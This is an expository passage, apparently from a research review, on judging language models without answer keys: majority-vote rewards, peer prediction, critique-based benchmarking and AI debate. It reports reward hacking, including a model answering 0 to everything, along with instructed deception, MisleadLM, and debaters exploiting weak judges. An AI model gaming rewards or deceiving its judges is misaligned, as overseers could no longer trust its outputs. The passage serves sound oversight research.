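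### A model that answered 0 to everything

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions and rewarded it for matching its own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell after about 500 steps.

At step 846, the model answered one question about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration and another about the maximum speed of a wheel. In its working, it reached the correct answer to both, 68.4 grams for the first and a short formula for the second, but it then gave 0 as its final answer to each. All its other attempts at both questions also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward.

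The model's working suggests that it could still solve these problems. A different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, as with GPT-4 and the prime numbers. The almost random text in the earlier experiment suggests more serious damage.

Reading the answers would have revealed either collapse, even to someone who knew none of the right ones, because a question about a sugar solution and a question about a wheel should not have the same answer. A model that settles on a different wrong answer to each question is much harder to catch. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, saw signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 competition problems. The share of attempts that matched the majority answer rose much faster than when they trained with correct answers. After about 125 steps, that share was close to its maximum, and accuracy had levelled off too.

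Across three tests, rewarding the majority answer raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 51.6%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 78.7%. That gap overstates how much an answer key would help on new problems, because the models trained on the test questions and could have memorized the correct answers. But it shows that rewarding the majority answer stopped improving the models while they still had many mistakes left to correct.

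Levelling off like this is less harmful than a collapse, and the training method helps to explain it. Each attempt's reward counts only relative to the average for that problem, so once all the attempts agree, the problem no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues think this is why their model stayed accurate when they trained it on only 30 problems. With thousands of problems, there is always some disagreement left to remove, and the model can remove all of it by giving the same answer to every problem.

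### Why wrong majority answers can still improve a model

If training on a problem changed only the model's answers to that problem, training on majority answers would just make the model give its usual answer more often, and could never correct a wrong one. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) found that it does correct some, and they explain why a model can improve even though many of the answers it trains on are wrong.

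Each training step changes the model's internal numbers by the sum of the changes that the individual problems would produce. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, with 64 to 128 problems per step, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem, and the rest came from the others. A single wrong majority answer therefore does little harm, but many can do harm if they push the model in the same direction.

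The effect of many problems depends on how well their contributions align. For B contributions of typical size s, with an average alignment ρ between pairs (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the size of the sum is given by:

size² = B × s² × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the total grows only with the square root of B, because the contributions mostly cancel. If ρ is above zero, the total eventually grows in proportion to B. Wilson and colleagues measured ρ before training and found values of 0.007 to 0.022 for contributions based on correct answers. For the errors that majority answers introduced, ρ was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. At 256 problems, the bracket is between 2.7 and 6.6 for the correct contributions and about 1.1 for the errors, so the correct contributions add up while the errors mostly cancel.

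They then compared different kinds of wrong reward on the same set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column of the table shows how closely each reward's effect on the model matches the effect of correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means training would push the model away from the right answers. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

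| Reward | Answers with a wrong reward | Match with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

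In the last three rows, the researchers reversed the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. Random errors in 20.4% of the rewards left the direction unchanged, but systematic errors in the same share nearly destroyed it.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this for some models. They replaced the correct answers to some of the training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse once half of the answers were wrong, and in mathematics they learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones.

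Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After training on majority answers, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would explain. None of the 66 was used in training, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt raised by random rewards applies here too, because this is another Qwen model.

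Correct rewards still produced a better model, as the gains on all of MATH-500 show.

| Reward | Gain for a single answer | Gain for the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |
| Correct answer | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |

A developer who tested only single answers would see almost no difference between the two methods. The second column shows that most of the gain from majority answers came from the model giving its usual answer more often. That is a gain in capability, but it stops once the model always gives its usual answer. Correct rewards changed more of the model's usual answers.

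### What separates improvement from collapse

The papers disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps of 256 problems, or about 5,000 problems, while the model that collapsed on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps were not quite independent and built up slightly faster than random errors would. After step 15, their model's output became much more varied, a change they did not analyse. Their result explains the early gains but does not rule out a later collapse.

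The number of problems in each step may also matter. In Wilson and colleagues' main model, the useful signal began to outweigh the random part at around 40 to 50 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, which would have made each update less reliable. But random errors can cancel over many steps, so the small number of problems probably did not cause the collapse by itself.

A model also needs some skill to begin with. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded majority answers, only models with extra training in mathematics kept improving. A Llama model failed at first, but learned from majority answers after the researchers trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with fully worked reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

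Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They could select these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the model's answers already agreed most. After three passes, accuracy was close to that from training on the full collection with correct answers. This is useful for training, but questions that nobody can answer are unlikely to be among the easiest third.

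Another remedy was to collect the majority answers once, from the original model, and never update them. A model then can't earn rewards by answering "0" to everything. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, however, the original model's answers were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that correct answers would have produced. Both findings could be right, since fixed answers prevent the model from finding new ways to agree with itself but also repeat the same mistakes throughout training.

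The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems was highest. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at about the same step. All the problems were competition mathematics, though, and as with any surrogate test, the result may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

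Wilson and colleagues expect majority answers to fail when the same misconception affects many problems. Such a misconception is hard to rule out for questions beyond human competence. If the model has learned a false theory, its errors on many problems could add up, pushing it in the same direction.

Suppose that after such training, a model's attempts at unanswered questions match its majority answer 95% of the time, up from 60%. Both improvement and collapse would cause this rise, so it isn't evidence for either. The developer could compare the model's answers with those of an outside model not involved in the training. If the trained model now answers "0" to everything, it will match the outside model less often than before. It will match more often if it has found more of the right answers, but also if it has settled on a misconception that the outside model shares, and counting matches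 doesn't distinguish these two cases. Peer prediction is meant to extract more information from the same answers by scoring a model on how well its answers predict those of other models.

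## Scoring a model by how well its answers predict other models' answers

Economists devised peer prediction to get honest opinions from people when nobody could check the answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed it for ratings of products and sellers. The system uses one person's rating to predict another's, then pays the first person according to how good the prediction was. Each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

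*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) also uses people's predictions of each other's answers. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, so someone with a minority view has no reason to side with the majority.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4 rather than the obvious 3, the ratio of the radii, because travelling around the larger circle adds one turn. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

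Suppose 100 people answer the puzzle and predict how many of the others will say 4. Seventy people say 3 and expect 5% to say 4. The other 30 say 4 but can see why 3 is tempting, so they expect only 20% to agree with them. The average prediction is 9.5%, but 30% actually say 4. A simplified version of Prelec's method that uses this average would therefore favour 4, even though most people say 3.

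The intuition is that people who know more can predict the mistakes of people who know less, but not the reverse. The method works only if the better-informed people realise that others will go wrong. If the 30 had thought the puzzle easy and expected 90% to say 4, the average prediction for 4 would have been 30.5%, and the method would have narrowly favoured 3.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues do not ask the models to predict each other. They give the prediction to a separate model, called the expert, which is often much smaller. The source is the model whose answer receives the score, and the target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is:

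score = log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

A source scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, if its answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is its average as a source.

In the experiments, the expert reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt includes both students' answers to three earlier questions, followed by a new question and Alice's answer. A program then measures the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer.

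The answers typically run to hundreds of words, so most of the score comes from the reasoning rather than the final answer. This lets the method score essays and long arguments, for which nobody could count matching answers. But a source may also score higher for using the same wording as the target, even if the two reach different conclusions.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes all the models and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same probability for each combination of answers. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model or expert a higher expected payoff.

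*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that in the original method, honesty is only one equilibrium among many, and uninformative equilibria can score at least as well. Qiu and colleagues' score partly fixes this. Models that gave the same answer to everything would earn zero, because seeing one answer would not improve the prediction of another. But other strategies can still score as well as honesty. For example, if every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts had learned to expect this, every score would stay the same.

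The second theorem drops the shared prior, which is unrealistic for models trained on different data. It assumes instead that the models and experts come from one varied population. In a large enough pool, a model can then expect to gain at most a small amount, ε, by being dishonest, because a lie that suits one expert's beliefs will not suit the others. The theorem holds if the number of models and the number of experts are each at least:

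16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly one model's answer can affect the probability of another's, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the developer needs almost 1,500 models and as many experts for the theorem's guarantee to apply, though a smaller pool may also work. Qiu and colleagues' experiments used only a handful of models, often with a single expert.

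Both theorems are about whether a model gains by reporting something other than what it believes. They don't show that the highest-scoring answer is true, because a model can honestly report a mistaken belief. They also assume that models choose their answers to maximise the score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from theory alone, one would expect the method to work only on models trained with it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it can judge other models.

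### Why comparing two versions needs a third model

To check an update, Qiu and colleagues suggest using the new version and its predecessor as the two participants. In theory, this comparison should always end in a tie. Bayes' rule implies that:

P(new answer given old answer) / P(new answer) = P(old answer given new answer) / P(old answer)

The logarithm of the left side is the old version's score, and the logarithm of the right side is the new version's. So when there are only two models, an expert whose probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule would score them equally on every question, no matter how much better one of them was. Like the proofs, this result leaves out rounds in which a model is its own target.

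A third model can break the tie. Take the three models from the previous section, which answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and make independent errors. If half the correct answers are "yes", an ideal expert would give these average scores:

| Source | Target: 90% model | Target: 80% model | Target: 70% model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model | – | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.172 |
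| 80% model | 0.120 | – | 0.029 | 0.149 |
| 70% model | 0.052 | 0.029 | – | 0.081 |

The totals rank the models correctly. If the 80% model is the old version and the 90% model is the new one, the new version scores higher only because its answers better predict those of the 70% model. As with counting matches, the developer still has to assume that most of the models do better than chance, because a model that was right 10% of the time would score the same as one that was right 90% of the time.

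Real experts do not obey Bayes' rule exactly, so two models can get different scores. Qiu and colleagues tested pairs of copies of one model, telling one copy to be honest and the other to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the model. An ideal expert would have scored both copies equally, so these differences come from how particular experts depart from Bayes' rule. To find out which experts depart from it in a useful way, a developer has to test them on questions with known answers.

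### Strong and weak models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the answer keys only to check the results. In one experiment, the participants were three Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the only expert was Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion. Larger models tended to get higher scores across the domains.

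The researchers wanted to assess the reasoning as well as the final answer, so they used model size as a stand-in for quality, assuming that larger models in the same family reason better. That assumption is sensible for three Llama models, but most updates leave a model's size unchanged, so size can't show whether they helped.

The correlation between the scores and accuracy, using each model's average in each domain, was 0.50 overall, 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics, and 0.33 in other domains. It was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

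For individual answers, the results depended heavily on the expert. Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with a model judge that rates each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answer was right. The participants had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
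| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better when the experts were small, while judges needed to be larger. With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues say the correlations are low because an answer can only be right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. That explains little of the gap, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with correctness. It also cannot make a positive correlation negative.

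### Deceptive models and weak judges

Most of the other experiments tested whether the scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of a model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the researchers told some of them to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

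Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out much of the answer alone, but a weak juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more harm. The pattern is not universal, since the best result in the tests with pairs of copies came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion.

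Honest copies of a model resemble each other, so the method may simply reward resemblance to the majority. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three families of models and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They also tried MisleadLM, a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. Small experts still did well in both tests.

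The majority did matter in another experiment, which used four copies of Llama, with Mistral 7B as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

The score can also be used as a training reward. Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It did better than when they used a judge with 7 billion parameters.

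This is good evidence that the score can reverse one kind of harm, but only three of the four copies in the pool needed to be honest for the majority to favour true answers. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive. The training seems to have restored answers the model could already give, without making it more capable than it was originally.

These tests also measure honesty more than capability. A model may know the right answer and hide it to deceive, or it may honestly give a wrong answer because it is damaged.

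### Related methods and criticism

Other researchers have tested similar methods, though not this exact one. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) had a model judge whether two texts came from the same source, instead of which was better. The texts were summaries, translations and reviews of scientific papers. They wanted pairs of faithful texts to score higher than pairs in which one text was misleading or careless. This happened 73% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a judge that also saw the source and 50% expected by chance.

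Robertson and Koyejo also tested an earlier form of peer prediction, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to text, as Qiu and colleagues' version does. It succeeded 64% to 74% of the time on summaries and translations but only 42% of the time on reviews of scientific papers, so it may be unreliable for expert work. They add that shared information does not guarantee quality. A model might raise its score by padding its text with details from the source, but they did not test this attack.

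*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score to train three small models together. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. The less a model's answer helped predict the reference, the more training changed that model. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests. This supports using such scores in training, but the reference was not independent, because the model that produced it had seen the other models' answers.

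A more basic criticism is that other models are an imperfect substitute for the truth. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, points out that two models can't share more information than either has about the task. Suppose two observers report a coin toss, and each is independently right 90% of the time. On the scale used for the scores above, each report carries 0.37 units of information about the toss, but only 0.22 about the other report.

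Robertson proposes running one model many times instead. If an answer it gives to one question recurs sooner when it is asked that question again than when it is asked different ones, its answers carry information about the question. A model that answered "0" to everything would score zero, but a model would get the highest possible score if it gave every question a different wrong answer and repeated that answer on every run.

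If developers can check some answers, peer prediction may not be worth using. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied settings such as students grading each other's work. They showed that occasionally rewarding agreement with a trusted evaluator gives stronger incentives for honesty, with fewer checks, than many peer-prediction schemes. A developer could mix questions with known answers into a test, as long as the model could not tell them from the others. That would encourage honesty on the questions without known answers but would not reveal their right answers.

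### How an update changes the score

Suppose a developer uses peer prediction to score the old and new versions of a model, with the same expert and the same pool of other models. If the update made the new version's answers random or all the same, its score should fall, which would correctly indicate damage.

An update that makes the model right when all the others are wrong is harder to judge. Imagine that every other model answers 3 to the rolling-circle puzzle, and that the expert initially gives this answer a probability of 0.6. The old version also answers 3, which raises the probability to 0.8 and scores 0.29. The new version correctly answers 4. If this leads the expert to expect 4 from the target too, the probability of 3 falls to 0.4 and the new version scores −0.41, so the developer would mistake the improvement for damage.

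The new version could score higher by explaining that people often say 3 because they forget the extra turn. This might help the expert predict the target's mistake, but the new version would beat the old one only if the expert's probability for 3 rose above 0.8. An equally correct answer that did not mention the common mistake could still score lower than the old version's.

In their talk, Qiu and colleagues also point out that a model gains nothing by reporting a piece of information if it knows no other model has it. They suggest using a large and varied pool of models, so that none can be sure it is the only one, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

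A mistake shared by the pool causes the opposite error. If the old version answered 4 and the updated version answered 3, the score would rise from −0.41 to 0.29 even though the model had lost a correct answer. Adding more models helps only if some of them don't make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that even models from different families tend to err in the same direction on the same estimation questions.

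Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing it on questions with known answers. The test should include questions that most of the pool gets wrong, like the rolling-circle puzzle, to check whether the expert gives higher scores to the few models that get them right. An ordinary set of questions would be a poor test of this, because most of the pool may answer them correctly.

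## Accepting answers that no critic can refute

Nobody examines a model's reasons under peer prediction, so a model that correctly answers 4 to the rolling-circle puzzle can lose points if the other models answer 3. It would do better if it could point out their mistake. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, not 3, so its path is four times as long as the small circle's circumference. Someone who got the puzzle wrong can check this explanation.

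Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking around claims of this kind, for questions whose answers people cannot verify as a whole. An answer counts as correct if no critic manages to refute it.

### Witnesses of error

A witness of error is proof that an answer is wrong, which an adjudicator can verify by reading only a small part of the answer. It may be a counterexample to a claimed lemma, a mistake in one line of algebra, an input that makes a program fail, or two statements that contradict each other. Even if nobody can confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, a mathematician can often check whether one line follows from the line before.

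If adjudicators accept only valid witnesses, a single accepted witness proves the answer wrong. Finding no witness is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the critics may have missed an error or failed to demonstrate it in the time they had. Stronger critics might still refute the answer.

Some wrong answers can't be refuted with a short piece of evidence. Marro and colleagues give the example of answers that claim something exists without constructing it. If a model wrongly claims that there is a very large number with a certain property, but doesn't name the number, no single counterexample can refute the claim. The method is also unsuitable for matters of taste.

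### The protocol

Each round involves two models, an author and an answerer.

1. The author writes a question and its own answer.
2. The answerer can attack both. If adjudicators agree that the author's answer is wrong or that the question is badly posed, the question drops out.
3. The answerer writes its own answer. If it fails to produce one, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims that it contains a specific fault.
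5. If the author claims a fault, the two models argue about it for up to five turns each. The other models in the trial then vote on the claim. A unanimous verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides.

The second step prevents an author from winning with questions that have no answer. It does not catch a mistake that both models make, because the answerer will find nothing wrong with it.

The author can also object that an answer skips too many steps for anyone to verify it. If the adjudicators agree, the answerer loses. A model might therefore do worse after an update that made it more capable, because it skips steps it no longer needs to write down.

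Another rule favours the answerer, who wins if the author identifies the wrong fault, even if the adjudicators noticed the real one. For example, the author might call a proof circular when its real fault is that it omits a case.

### Rating answerers and questions

The rating model is the Rasch formula from the comparison of test items, with survival in place of a match with an answer key:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(answerer strength − question difficulty)))

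An answerer with a strength of 3 has an 88% chance of surviving on a question with a difficulty of 1, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 4. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the results, as an average for its author plus an adjustment for that question.

A question can look easy because most models can answer it or because its author overlooks wrong answers. The formula treats both cases the same way, which gives some protection against poor critics, since an unrefuted answer to a question that looks easy does little to raise a model's rating. But if an author overlooks one answerer's errors more often than another's, the ratings will favour the first answerer.

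### A trial in mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale were among the strongest available at the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi 4 and Llama 4 Maverick were much weaker at mathematics. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models attempted every question it wrote. This produced 352 questions and 2,464 attempts.

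After the invalid questions dropped out, 1,897 attempts remained, and the answer survived in 1,226 of them, or 65%. The strong models produced a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 produced only eight, even with up to five tries per area. People with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science ruled on 61 claims in the main trial and 125 in preliminary rounds. The human work took about 90 hours.

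The answerers' ratings agreed well with their results in three mathematics contests from 2025, with rank correlations of 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT. Ratings fitted to four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92.2% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the answer would survive.

Most of this success comes from the wide gap between the two groups of models. On AIME, the strong models scored between 89% and 96%, and the weak ones between 6% and 20%. A method that put the strong group first but ordered the models within each group at random would correlate with the contest results at 0.76 on average. The 95% intervals around all three reported correlations include 0.76.

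The next table combines the published survival rates for individual pairs of models.

| Author and critic | Strong answerers | Weak answerers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 509 of 528 survived (96%) | 97 of 704 survived (14%) |
| Weak model | 380 of 380 survived (100%) | 240 of 285 survived (84%) |

An answer usually survives unless a weak model is answering a strong model's question. That rule alone correctly predicts 91.5% of these outcomes, almost as many as the fitted ratings do.

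The trial therefore provides good evidence that the method can tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but very little evidence that it can tell apart two versions of one model. The four strong models lost only 19 of their 908 rounds, and 15 of those losses were on questions by GPT-5.2, which never faced its own criticism. Suppose an update to a strong model halved its failure rate from 4% to 2%. On the 132 questions from the other three strong authors, the developer would expect about five failures before the update and three after, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

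### Answers that only the author checked

Of the 1,226 surviving answers, 1,201 survived because the author accepted them. No other model or person examined those answers, so 98% of the successes depended on one critic's judgement. When authors objected, the other models unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10. Unfounded objections therefore seem to have been rare, but these figures don't show how many errors the authors missed.

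If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, critics find a share d of its wrong answers, and adjudicators never uphold an objection to a right one, then:

survival rate = 1 − (1 − a)d

The table applies this to an old version with 60% of its answers correct and a new version with 70%.

| Share of errors the critic finds | Old version survives | New version survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70% |
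| 80% | 68% | 76% |
| 40% | 84% | 88% |

A weaker critic makes both versions look better and brings their scores closer together. The new version still scores higher in every row. But if the developer tested the old version with the weakest critic and the new version with the 80% critic, the score would fall from 84% to 76% even though the model had improved. The developer therefore needs to test both versions with the same questions, critics and adjudicators.

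The trial shows how large this effect might be. Weak models' answers survived 84% of the time when a weak model wrote the question and criticised the answer, and 14% of the time when a strong model did both. Strong models may write harder questions, find more mistakes, or both. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because each model criticised only the answers to its own questions. Having a strong model recheck the answers that weak critics accepted would help separate them.

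### Replacing the human adjudicators

Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with weak models to simulate a future in which AI has outmatched people. GPT-3.5 agreed with the people's verdicts on 57 of 61 claims (93.4%), only two more than GPT-5.2 (90.2%). The answerers' ranking hardly changed whichever model replaced the people, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.

The stable ranking is weak evidence. People had ruled on only 44 claims about answers, in a trial with 1,897 outcomes, so even a careless replacement could not have changed much.

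The agreement on individual claims is more informative, but the claims may have been easy to judge, since GPT-3.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.5 on all of them. A claim also went to a person whenever the voting models gave different reasons for their verdicts, even if they all thought the objection was valid. The people could use language models to help them understand a problem, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

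GPT-3.5 may not have needed to check the mathematics. The adjudicators read the argument between the two models, and their instructions told them to treat any concession by the answerer as confirmation that the author was right. A weak judge can recognise a concession. Concessions would no longer help the judge if developers trained models to win these arguments, because that training would discourage models from conceding.

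The weak models also stand in for people only in being less capable. The trial left out disputes that no qualified person could settle, and a superhuman system might also make errors whose witnesses are short by its own standards but take a person months to follow. None of the models had been trained to hide errors from a weaker judge. The results support using less capable adjudicators for the kinds of mistakes that models made in early 2026, which human experts could understand.

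### Debate before a weaker judge

The method is closely related to AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. The judge does not have to follow every part of the argument, because the debaters can narrow it to one disputed point.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result about debate. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE. Computer scientists believe many of these questions are far too hard for such a judge to answer alone. Real models do not play perfectly, so researchers have had to test debate by experiment.

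Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies when the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. But in some of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrank when judges had the text too, so part of the benefit came from learning what the text contained. Debaters have no such text to quote when the question is an open mathematical problem.

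Elasky and colleagues tested an arrangement much closer to the one in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct, both with and without the critic's response, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the known answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

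| Proposer and critic | Judge | Improvement with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was 7.3 points.

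The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges in the first three rows did their own checking at least 91% of the time with a critic present. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise mostly summarised the critic's assessment. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a judge.

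When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a faulty solution rather than invented a fault. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an approval ends the round and nobody checks it, so such mistakes would go unnoticed. In the first three pairs, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without the later rounds of argument. If that also holds for mathematics, a developer would do better to add a second critic than to run five turns of argument with the first.

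### People and weak models respond differently

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Each judge chose between two statements written for the study, one true and one false, about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as "mirror life". The judge then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

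| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. People improved after debates but not after hearing from a single consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Gemma, a small model, did much worse after the debates.

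In this experiment, a developer who used Gemma to predict how people would respond would have got the direction wrong. The finding does not contradict the agreement between GPT-3.5 and the human adjudicators, because judging a specific claim of error may be easier than choosing between two persuasive cases. But it means nobody can assume a weak model is a good substitute for a person without checking on the specific task.

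The human result is also modest, since guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, which left them less to gain, and no outside experts had verified the statements.

Two other findings suggest that judging will get harder as models improve. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that oversight in four games, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

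### Asking a critic about both versions

A developer can adapt the method to judge an update. In the earlier example of 30 changed answers, each question has exactly one correct answer. An outside critic examines both versions' answers without knowing which version gave which answer. It refutes 12 of the old answers and 5 of the new ones, and adjudicators correctly uphold all 17 objections.

The old version was therefore wrong at least 12 times and the new one at least 5 times. The net change in correct answers must lie between −18 and +25, which is narrower than the original range of −30 to +30 but still includes both gains and losses.

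This comparison also shows that the critic missed some errors, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. If the 17 refuted answers belong to 17 different questions, the critic refuted neither answer on the other 13, so it missed at least one error on each. It found 17 of at least 30 errors, or at most 57%.

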